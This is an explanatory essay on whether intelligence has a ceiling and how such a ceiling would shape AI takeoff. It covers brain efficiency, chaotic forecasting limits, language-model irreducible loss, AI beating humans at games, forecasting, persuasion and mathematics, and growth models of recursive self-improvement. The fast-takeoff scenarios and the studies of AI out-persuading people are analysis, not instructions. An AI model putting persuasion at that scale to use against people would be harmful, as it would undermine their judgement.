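Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, also consulted physicists while estimating how much computing power would match a brain. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit. David Wolpert, who helped prove the no free lunch theorem, says in *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its fibre. He expects this process to be far from the theoretical limits.

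### A brain the size of a factory

A bigger problem for the argument is that a limit on efficiency does not limit size, even if Cannell is right about efficiency. A commenter under *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* pointed out that a superintelligence could build "a brain the size of a factory". A machine as efficient as a human brain could run 50 million brains' worth of computation on a gigawatt. Cannell estimated that a human-like program on graphics chips (GPUs) would need a kilowatt or less, so a gigawatt could still run at least a million of them.

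Signals take longer to cross a larger machine, but the delays would be small compared with a brain's. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres per second and take a millisecond to cross 10 centimetres. A signal in a wire travels at about half the speed of light and crosses a building 100 metres wide in less than a thousandth of a millisecond.

Cannell answers that an AI couldn't get enough chips quickly. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), he estimated that the world had fewer than a million high-end GPUs, which together could perform about $10^{26}$ operations per day. He thought that training a human-level AI would take between $10^{24}$ and $10^{26}$ operations, and assumed that each level above human would take ten times as many as the last. If training a human-level AI takes $10^{26}$ operations, even the first level above human would take ten days on all the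 world's chips. With the low estimate, he allows perhaps three levels in a week, though his figures give two levels in just over a day and the third after eleven days.

These estimates quickly became outdated. The gigawatt data centre in the table could alone perform almost $10^{26}$ operations per day, about as many as Cannell estimated for the entire world's supply in 2023. His argument also assumes that each improvement requires a larger training run, but better software could get more from the same chips. Cannell doubts that software can suddenly become many times more efficient, because evolution and human researchers both arrived at neural networks. In a comment on DaemonicSigil's post, he admits that this part of his case is "softer and less quantitative". He calls fast takeoff "possible but unlikely", and he doesn't rule out machines greatly surpassing people.

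### What limits a brain

Brains face much tighter limits than computers. According to Douglas Fox in Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011), the brain is 2% of an adult's weight but uses 20% of the energy the body spends at rest, and 65% in newborns. The body also has to remove the resulting heat, using blood and sweat.

Larger brains have longer axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, so signals take longer to arrive. A signal takes more than 100 times longer to cross an elephant's brain than a honeybee's. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and increases signal speed by only about 40%.

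Evolution could instead pack more neurons into the same space by making them smaller, but this would make them unreliable. A neuron produces its signals by opening valves called ion channels, and heat sometimes opens one at random. In a thick axon, the other channels counteract it, but in an axon only 150 to 200 nanometres wide, one channel can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false signals per second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

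A baby's head also has to fit through the pelvis of a mother who walks upright. Fox mentions this but sets it aside, because humans might evolve a way round it.

Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, estimates the size at which the drawbacks of a larger brain outweigh the benefits. As primate brains get bigger, white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, grows faster than the rest. It makes up 9% of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35% of ours, and would make up about half of a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres. Hofman concludes that processing capacity peaks at around 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the size of a human brain.

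Some of the trade-off is visible among people. Hänggi, Jäncke and colleagues found in *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* that larger human brains have relatively fewer connections between the hemispheres and more within each one. They interpret this as compensation for longer delays.

### A ceiling for primates

It isn't clear that humans have reached even the upper limit of primate intelligence. Hofman says that we have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence, which is an odd conclusion if processing capacity peaks at more than twice our brain size. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin told Fox that he expects diminishing returns rather than a hard limit.

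A limit for one kind of brain also needn't hold for another. In rodents, neurons get larger as the brain grows, and a rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. A biologist who had studied only rodents might reasonably have concluded that no animal could have that many neurons. Primates avoid the problem because most of their neurons stay small. Birds seem to do better still, since *Biology, geometry and information* describes their brains as much smaller and lighter than mammals' brains but capable of comparable intelligence.

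The best biological evidence for a general ceiling is that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have very different brains but use the same basic circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation. Fox takes this as a sign that there may be little left to improve in the design. But that would be true only of designs that use neurons. Engineers can start again with different materials, whereas evolution has to work with parts that animals have had for half a billion years, which one biologist in the article compares to building a battleship from modified aeroplane parts. *[LINK] "The Limits of Intelligence"*, a forum post about the article, points out that Fox doesn't discuss machines made of other materials.

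The birth canal and the energy available from food limit the size of human brains but not of computers, which have other limits. Yampolskiy writes in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* that we are obviously far from any limit set by the amount of matter available for building computers.

### Weather and the forecast horizon

A machine with unlimited computing power would still have only its data to reason from, and some outcomes depend on details that nobody can measure. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error at the start is $\delta_0$ and it grows at a rate $\lambda$, it reaches a size $\Delta$, too large for a useful forecast, after a time

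$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

If errors double every day and a half, measurements that are ten times more precise extend the forecast by five days, and measurements that are a thousand times more precise extend it by only fifteen. Returns diminish but have no ceiling, because a sufficiently precise measurement would still allow a forecast of any length.

There may be a true limit to how far ahead the weather can be predicted. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors grow faster at smaller scales, so an error in measuring a gust of wind affects the forecast of a thundercloud much sooner than an error in measuring a thundercloud affects the forecast of a storm system. Each improvement in the detail of measurements therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first adds five days, the second two and a half, and each later one half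 as much as the last, the total never exceeds ten days, however fine the measurements.

In 2019, Fuqing Zhang and colleagues used detailed global weather models to test how far ahead weather can be predicted. Useful forecasts of day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes reached about ten days ahead, and cutting the errors in the starting measurements by 90% added up to five more days. If those figures are right, no forecaster could predict the weather there much more than 50% further ahead than today's best.

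Even this ceiling is in dispute. In 2025, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions for GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, and got useful forecasts more than 30 days ahead. They chose the adjustments using the weather that followed, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. When they gave the adjusted starting conditions to a different model, its forecasts improved much less, so some of the adjustments must have corrected faults in GraphCast.

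In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger draws the general conclusion that chaos limits some predictions in a way that more intelligence can't overcome. This is a good argument against the idea that a superintelligence could foresee everything, but it doesn't put a low ceiling on what one could do. Nobody can predict the weather on a given day next year, but people can predict that July will be warmer than January, and they can build roofs without knowing when it will rain. An AI pursuing a particular outcome could also keep correcting its course instead of predicting every step in advance.

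### Irreducible loss in language models

Language models have a similar limit. During training, a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss measures how badly it does on average. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the loss of several hundred models with the formula

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The last two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow, but the 1.69 stays. Researchers call it the irreducible loss, because text is partly unpredictable. A reader can't know for certain which name a novelist will give the next character.

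DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so the formula gives it a loss of about 1.94 (1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, with each term rounded). By the same formula, an infinitely large model with infinite data would reduce the loss by only 13%, to 1.69. The exact floor is uncertain. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to data from the same study and estimated the floor at 1.82.

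A 13% reduction in loss could still accompany a large gain in ability, because the loss averages over every token, and most tokens take little intelligence to predict. Suppose a mathematical text has 1,000 tokens, and only one of them, the answer to a hard problem, is difficult to work out. If a model raises the probability it gives to the correct answer from 1% to 99%, its average loss falls by less than 0.005, so it could get much better at mathematics with little change in its loss. The irreducible loss limits how well a model can predict text, but it doesn't show how close the model is to the limit on any other ability.

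### The falling apple

People also disagree about how much a mind could learn from very little data. In *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a civilisation of very intelligent people who receive a few pictures from outside their universe and work out a great deal about the world the pictures came from. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory.

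*Brain Efficiency* explains that an ideal learner can rule out about half of its remaining hypotheses with each bit of data, and a single picture of an apple contains millions of bits. But most of those bits describe the apple's colour or the camera's noise, and can't help the learner choose between theories of gravity.

A 2023 reply, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, argues that the frames don't contain enough information, because much simpler laws explain them equally well. Three frames are just enough to calculate one acceleration. Under Newton's law, gravity increases by about three parts in ten million over a one-metre fall, and the corrections from relativity are less than one part in a billion. A webcam whose pixels each cover a millimetre can't detect either effect, so the simplest theory that fits is that apples accelerate downwards at a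 constant rate.

Yudkowsky said only that relativity would be under consideration, and a machine that listed every simple theory might well include it. But the list would also contain a vast number of wrong theories, and the machine would have no way to pick out the right one. His broader point, that people could learn more from the data they already have, doesn't depend on the apple example, and a real AI would have far more than three frames to work with.

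Language models have so far needed more data than people. Cannell estimates that GPT-3, from 2020, trained on about 100 billion words, while an older person has taken in perhaps 10 billion. He thinks the comparison is somewhat unfair, because people also see and touch the things that words describe. The comparison also covers only one early model, and future systems may learn more efficiently.

The history of astronomy has examples of both problems, too little thought and too little data. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used existing observations of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet must be, and astronomers found Neptune close to that position. In 1859 he found that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory and again proposed an unknown planet, later called Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it during solar eclipses and never found it, because the real explanation for the orbit was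 general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A more intelligent mind might have found that explanation sooner. But Le Verrier's reasoning was much the same both times, and only observation could show which planet existed.

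## How far machines have gone beyond human performance

When a machine beats every person at a task, the limit on performance must be at least as high as the machine's own level, so the best human performance falls short of the limit by at least the machine's lead. If machines stop improving soon after passing people, the limit may be close, but they can also stop for other reasons, such as developers lacking data or interest.

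### Games

Checkers, also called English draughts, is one of the few serious games whose limit we know. In 2007, researchers proved that two players who make no mistakes will draw. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates superhuman play to 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew with pancreatic cancer. Tinsley had lost fewer than ten games in more than forty years. He was already close to the limit, so even a perfect player would have drawn with him almost every time.

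The 2007 proof shows how to secure a draw in checkers from the starting position, but not how to take advantage of every mistake. Programs have almost no room left to improve at not losing, but AI Impacts points out that they could still get better at beating weaker players.

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results. If one player's rating is $D$ points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

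$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

with a draw counting as half a point. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts beginners at about 800 and the highest rating any human has reached at 2882. Lists that rate chess programs put the best at roughly 3,600, a lead of about a third of the whole human range. By the formula, the best human in history would score between one and two points in a hundred games against such a program. This is only a rough comparison, because the programs get their ratings by playing each other.

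The strongest chess programs draw nearly all their games against each other from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers make them start from unbalanced openings. Perfect play therefore probably leads to a draw, and a perfect player might rarely beat today's best programs.

Handicaps are a better measure of how far people are from the limit. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander says that when computers first beat the world champion, a one-pawn handicap was enough for the best humans to win again. Machines can now give away about 2.4 pawns. Alexander estimates that three pawns is about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. The third pawn is taking somewhat longer than the first two, but he thinks it is too early to say progress is levelling off.

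In Go, the weaker player can place extra stones on the board before the game starts. Before Go programs were strong, top professionals guessed that they would need three or four extra stones against a perfect player. In January 2018, the Chinese program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, then the top-ranked human, and still won. But Go programs are not perfect. In 2023, an American amateur won 14 out of 15 games against one of the strongest programs by using a trick that another program had discovered.

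### Crossing the human range

AI Impacts also estimated how long machines took to go from the level of a human beginner to beating the best humans. It took about 38 years in checkers, 49 in chess and, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), more than 30 in Go. Machines improved much faster at labelling photographs. AI Impacts (2020) found that programs took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures.

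These figures count against Bostrom's suggestion that the distance between a dull person and Einstein is tiny. If the human range were a small part of the scale of possible minds, we might expect machines to cross it quickly, but in board games they took decades. However, human engineers did all the work, and for much of that time they were waiting for faster computers. The computer scientist Ed Felten has used the slow rise of chess ratings as an argument for diminishing returns.

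Language models have crossed the human range in mathematics much faster. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, high school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024. By the end of 2025, AI systems were solving problems designed to be solvable only by the top human experts. That took about eighteen months, so crossing the human range does not always take decades, as it did in chess and Go.

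### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think games give a misleading picture of how far machines can surpass people. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that machines dominate chess because people are slow, and that speed is irrelevant in most areas. They expect AI to far exceed human performance in relatively few real-world mental tasks. In many others, they say, randomness in the world causes a high "irreducible error", and people are already close to that limit.

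They chose two areas to test this. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They admit that the predictions need some care, because it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience.

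*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, objects that people can't infer how random the world is from their own failures to predict it. For example, it says that humans had plateaued at about 40% accuracy in predicting the shapes of proteins before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. The 40% came from earlier programs, not from people working by hand. But experts had spent decades developing those programs, and someone looking at the plateau might well have mistaken it for irreducible error.

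The reply also criticises comparing AI with people who use AI, because any improvement in the AI then counts as an improvement in the people. Garry Kasparov argued until at least 2017 that a human with a computer could beat the best computer alone at chess, but according to the reply, the human partner had been useless since about 2013.

### Forecasting

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the true chance of an event is $p$ and the forecaster says $q$, the expected score is

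$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The second term is the forecaster's own error, which better judgement can reduce to zero. The first term is irreducible. If the favourite has a 60% chance of winning a football match, even a perfect forecaster averages 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

But the irreducible error depends on what the forecaster knows. A candidate might seem to have a 60% chance of winning to somebody who has read the polls, and a 95% chance to somebody who has also worked out what the undecided voters will do. For the second person, the irreducible error is below 0.05. We therefore can't infer the limit from human scores unless we also know that nobody could get more out of the available information.

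In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In a tournament that ran from January to April that year, Metaculus compared a team of ten professionals with a team of leading AI forecasters on 99 questions. On a scale where zero means equal performance, the AI team scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still did better than every AI.

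In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment had criticised this in April in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but the institute also lists this weakness. Good Judgment also pointed out that superforecasters were well ahead on questions from prediction platforms, which tend to need more judgement. By July, one AI system ranked above them on those questions too.

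In an earlier Metaculus Cup, described in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, humans took the top two places and an AI came third. In the cup that ended on 5 September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and that the cup doesn't test forecasts years ahead. One man built the winning system in less than 150 hours, for a couple of thousand dollars.

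Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has narrowly held so far. AI has caught up with trained humans, but nobody has shown that it is far ahead of them. *AI and Its Consequences*, by critics of their view, gave a 60% chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained humans working without AI at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. That is an easier standard than beating teams of people with tools. AI may also be weaker at some kinds of question. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a test about a year earlier found AI significantly worse at conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

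### How much better forecasts could get

If people are already near the upper limit of intelligence, AI should level off at about human level or slightly above it. Daniel Reeves expects this. A 2010 study he co-wrote found that prediction markets forecast sports results and box-office revenue only 3–6% more accurately than simple statistical models.

Alexander answers that sports leagues deliberately keep results uncertain, using salary caps and similar rules to make teams evenly matched. In the sports data, prediction markets beat a constant guess of 50% by 0.04 Brier points, but professional forecasters on Metaculus beat it by 0.13. Most Metaculus questions are about geopolitics. Alexander thinks AI is about 70% likely to go far beyond the best humans.

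Alexander guesses at the limit on forecasting skill using a scale on which an average person scores 0, professional superforecasters score 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. The best possible AI would score 56 if its advantage over people were like the advantage of markets over simple models, and 85 if it were like the advantage of machines over people in chess. He acknowledges that these analogies are loose.

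He translates the scores into an example. Suppose skilled forecasters have bet a market to 50% on an event that will in fact happen. On average, an AI with a score of 56 would say 54%, and one with a score of 85 would say 62%. Four percentage points sounds like almost nothing, but the average conceals larger differences on individual questions. Suppose that the AI's probabilities are accurate and that it says either $0.5+d$ or $0.5-d$, equally often. Its average forecast for the events that do happen is then

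$$(0.5+d)^2 + (0.5-d)^2 = 0.5 + 2d^2$$

For this to equal 54%, $d$ must be about 0.14. Among questions the market prices at 50%, the AI can then separate those with a 64% chance from those with a 36% chance. With an average of 62%, it can separate chances of about three in four from chances of one in four. Someone who could do either would make a great deal of money. According to Hindustan Times, a developer at the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so luck probably contributed.

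Some of AI's advantage comes from speed, which Narayanan and Kapoor thought seldom mattered. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen says a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He adds that AI forecasters still can't open some web pages that people can read, which suggests that easy improvements remain.

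Reeves agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that forecasting leaves little room to improve on human performance, but he draws the opposite conclusion about AI. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he predicts that AI will become wildly superhuman at most things, with forecasting as the exception. He compares the argument from forecasting to saying that superintelligence won't matter because AI can't beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. This is a good objection, since a task that nobody can do much better than anyone else is a poor test of how intelligent a machine can become.

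### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either a human or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

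| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them were then coached for another eight hours with a tool that showed how well each of their earlier conversations had worked and what the AI would have said at any point. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, whereas chess players have improved by studying programs that beat them. The researchers' main estimates put every individual persuader below the AI.

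The AI normally replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made it write messages of similar length at a similar speed, it lost its lead and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. These limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

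People may be near the limit for persuading somebody with fifty words every minute and a half, but a machine doesn't have to keep to that pace. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that speed is the main human weakness, but speed turned out to matter in persuasion.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own self-interest, which changing somebody's opinion of a policy doesn't test. The fourth experiment came closer, because participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test with a £20 bonus because people often give to charity willingly, and the same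 objection means this experiment doesn't show that an AI could persuade somebody to ruin themselves.

The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after four and a half months.

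### Mathematics and full marks

When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% fourteen months later and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two percentages aren't perfectly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problems and reduced their number from 50 to 43 between the two results, but those changes are far too small to explain the difference.

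A benchmark is saturated when models get full marks on it, so it can no longer show whether they are improving. Epoch gives ARC-AGI a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. With those values, its formula for expected scores predicts 98.4% for a model with a capability of 165 and 99.98% for one with a capability of 185. The gap in capability is as large as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch's index, but the scores differ by less than two points. A plot of scores over time would flatten below 100% because the models had almost no questions left to get right, and a reader might wrongly conclude that they had stopped improving.

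Unsolved problems avoid this for a while. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Tom Adamczewski and the mathematician Thomas Bloom present 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Bloom picked them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. An AI has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

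No human had solved any of these problems, so even a score of 3% goes beyond what people had achieved, and the models can't have memorised the answers. But a low score doesn't show that AI is near a limit, because some of the conjectures may be too hard for any mathematician, human or machine, to solve within the budget. By about the end of October, Epoch AI (2026) listed 17 of the problems as solved, but that count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so it doesn't measure the models' performance.

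Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says that by July AI had made significant contributions to research mathematics on its own. It gives the example of the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly the same distance apart. Some open problems stay open only because few people have tried them, but experts had worked on this one for decades. AI's contribution to it is therefore better evidence of room above human performance than any exam score.

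### Which tasks have little headroom

In the tasks where people perform close to the limit, the limit comes from the task itself and would apply equally to a mind a million times more capable than ours. Checkers is simple enough for a champion to play almost without mistakes, and sports results are so noisy that the best possible forecast is only a little better than an obvious one. These examples give no reason to expect a limit near human level in chess or mathematics, which are neither simple nor noisy and in which machines have gone well past us.

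A defender of the ceiling argument could reply that machines were bound to do well at these tasks, because a program can practise chess endlessly and a computer can check a proof. That is a fair point about how soon machines will pass people at other tasks. It isn't evidence that people are near the limit at those tasks, because we can't infer how well a task could be done from the fact that a machine does it worse than a person.

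The argument is most plausible for decisions whose results are slow, noisy and hard to score, such as choosing a business strategy. Designing AI involves both this kind of work and work that is easier to score. Machines could go far beyond human performance at writing programs and proving theorems, but predicting which line of research will succeed may be closer to geopolitical forecasting, in which machines have only recently matched the best people.

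## What a ceiling does to the speed of growth

A ceiling limits how far growth can go, but in the simplest model it affects the speed of growth only when a system gets close to it. That model is the logistic equation, which biologists use for populations that run out of room. Let $I$ be the amount of useful AI design work a system does per day, with human level at 1. Let $K$ be the ceiling and $g$ the growth rate far below it. Then

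$$\frac{dI}{dt} = gI\left(1-\frac{I}{K}\right)$$

While $I$ is small compared with $K$, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As $I$ approaches $K$, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. The time a system needs to go from human level to ten times human level is

$$t = \frac{1}{g}\ln\frac{10(K-1)}{K-10}$$

| Ceiling (human level = 1) | Time from 1 to 10, in units of $1/g$ |
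|---|---|
| None | 2.30 |
| 1,000 | 2.31 |
| 100 | 2.40 |
| 20 | 2.94 |
| 11 | 4.61 |
| 10 or lower | Never |

A ceiling at twenty times human level adds only 28% to the time a tenfold gain takes. If $1/g$ is a day, the gain takes 2.9 days instead of 2.3, and if $1/g$ is ten years, it takes 29 years instead of 23, so the ceiling doesn't change whether takeoff is fast or slow. A ceiling rules out a tenfold gain only if it is at ten times human level or lower.

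The ceiling matters even less if growth accelerates. If the rate of improvement is proportional to $I^2$ instead of $I$, doubling the system's ability quadruples that rate. Going from 1 to 10 then takes $0.90/g$ with no ceiling and $1.05/g$ with a ceiling of 20. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that explosive growth might be brief and still cover an enormous range of abilities, if the plateau is many orders of magnitude above the starting point.

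Even a very low ceiling doesn't guarantee a slow start. With a ceiling of 3, doubling from human level takes $1.39/g$, twice as long as with no ceiling. If $g$ is large, that is still a sudden jump, though only to a level moderately above ours. AI could also reach a ceiling in a single step. Suppose there is one best design for a given computer, and people build a poorly designed AI of roughly human ability before finding that design. If the AI then finds it, its successor is at the ceiling immediately.

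Some parts of AI development have low ceilings. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out basic calculations on a chip. A kernel that runs at 50% efficiency can get at most twice as fast, while other algorithms have already improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to.

Computing power may also set a ceiling on what better algorithms can achieve. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

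$$C = \min(A,T)\times T$$

Here $C$ is an AI's capability, $A$ is the quality of its algorithms and $T$ is the computing power used to train it. Once $A$ exceeds $T$, better algorithms no longer raise $C$, which stays at $T^2$ until the developer gets more chips. Ten times as much computing power raises this ceiling a hundredfold, but the chips take time to build and install. A ceiling like this could stop a takeoff within days without limiting how capable machines eventually become.

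### Returns on reinvested thinking

Growth can also fizzle out without a ceiling if each improvement contributes too little to the next. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) calls this contribution the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

He compares this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to is called $k$. The reaction dies out if $k$ is below 1 and grows exponentially if $k$ is above 1.

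For AI, we can think of $k$ as the size of each improvement compared with the one before. If $k$ is below 1 and engineers make an improvement of one unit, the total gain is

$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

That is 2 units if $k$ is 0.5 and 10 units if $k$ is 0.9. The system then stops improving until the engineers contribute something else.

The reactor also shows that $k$ alone doesn't determine the speed of growth. Fermi's reactor had a $k$ of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late and the reaction couldn't keep growing without them. If all the neutrons had come out at once, the same $k$ would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that improves by rewriting its own software could go through many rounds of improvement while another AI waited for a new chip factory.

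The argument for $k$ below 1, as Yudkowsky presents it, is that many problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. A system that invests an amount of work $w$ in itself therefore gains only $\log w$. If it reinvests that gain, it gets $\log(w + \log w)$. With a million units of work and base-10 logarithms, reinvesting raises the result only from 6 to 6.000003.

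Against this, he argues that evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this "incredibly oversimplified", and it is weak evidence about engineers, who search for designs very differently from evolution. His better argument is that agriculture, science and computers all helped people make further discoveries, but people couldn't use any of them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its discoveries to improve its own equivalents of brain size and neuron speed, so its returns may be higher than human history suggests.

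### Thorstad and Chalmers

Chalmers argues for an intelligence explosion using what he calls the proportionality thesis, that if a designer becomes more intelligent by some proportion, the systems it can design become more intelligent by at least the same proportion. A 10% gain in every generation compounds to a tenfold gain after 25 generations.

The argument is very sensitive to this assumption. Suppose the first gain is 10% and each later gain is a tenth smaller than the one before, so the second is 9% and the third is 8.1%. The last machine is then never more than about 2.65 times as intelligent as the first, however many generations follow.

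Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says the difference in their design abilities was fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad replies in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that such an observation can show only that returns are good near the human level, not that they stay good through many rounds of improvement. The example also doesn't measure what the thesis is about, since Turing's machines were useful without being more intelligent than he was.

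Thorstad gives several reasons to expect growth to slow, including physical limits, bottlenecks and good ideas becoming harder to find. For example, every billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but to less than one by the 2000s. He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the quantities it depends on, such as processing speed and memory.

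As Bostrom's ratio implies, falling productivity doesn't slow progress if research effort grows fast enough. In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping computer chips improving at their usual exponential rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher achieved much less, but the increase in their number made up for it. If AI can do the research, better AI could provide the extra research effort. Thorstad's evidence that improvement gets harder therefore doesn't show that it slows down.

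### Chess ratings and the choice of scale

In 2018, Ed Felten argued on the blog of CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre, that designing machines might be like playing chess. For more than 30 years, the Elo ratings of chess programs rose almost linearly while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. If machine design works the same way, a machine's rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. A machine with an intelligence of 100 would improve only twice as fast as one with an intelligence of 10. Intelligence at time $T$ would grow like $T\log T$, which is barely faster than linear growth.

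Felten calls Elo the natural measure of chess skill, but Elo is a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points added to the gap between two players multiplies the ratio of their expected scores by ten. If each doubling of computing power adds 50 points to a program's rating, ten doublings add 500 points and multiply that ratio by almost 18. The rating rises linearly with the number of doublings, while the ratio rises exponentially. Both scales describe the same games, as in Hutter's rescaling of chess.

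An intelligence explosion depends on how much faster a better designer can improve the next design. Chess ratings don't measure this, because chess programs don't write their successors. Felten says we can't know whether machine design is like chess, though he finds the similarity very plausible. His chess example fairly answers Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it isn't evidence that an explosion won't happen.

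### When research speeds itself up

Economists have a standard way to compare the growing difficulty of research with the growing effort behind it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* traces recent models of AI research back to an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

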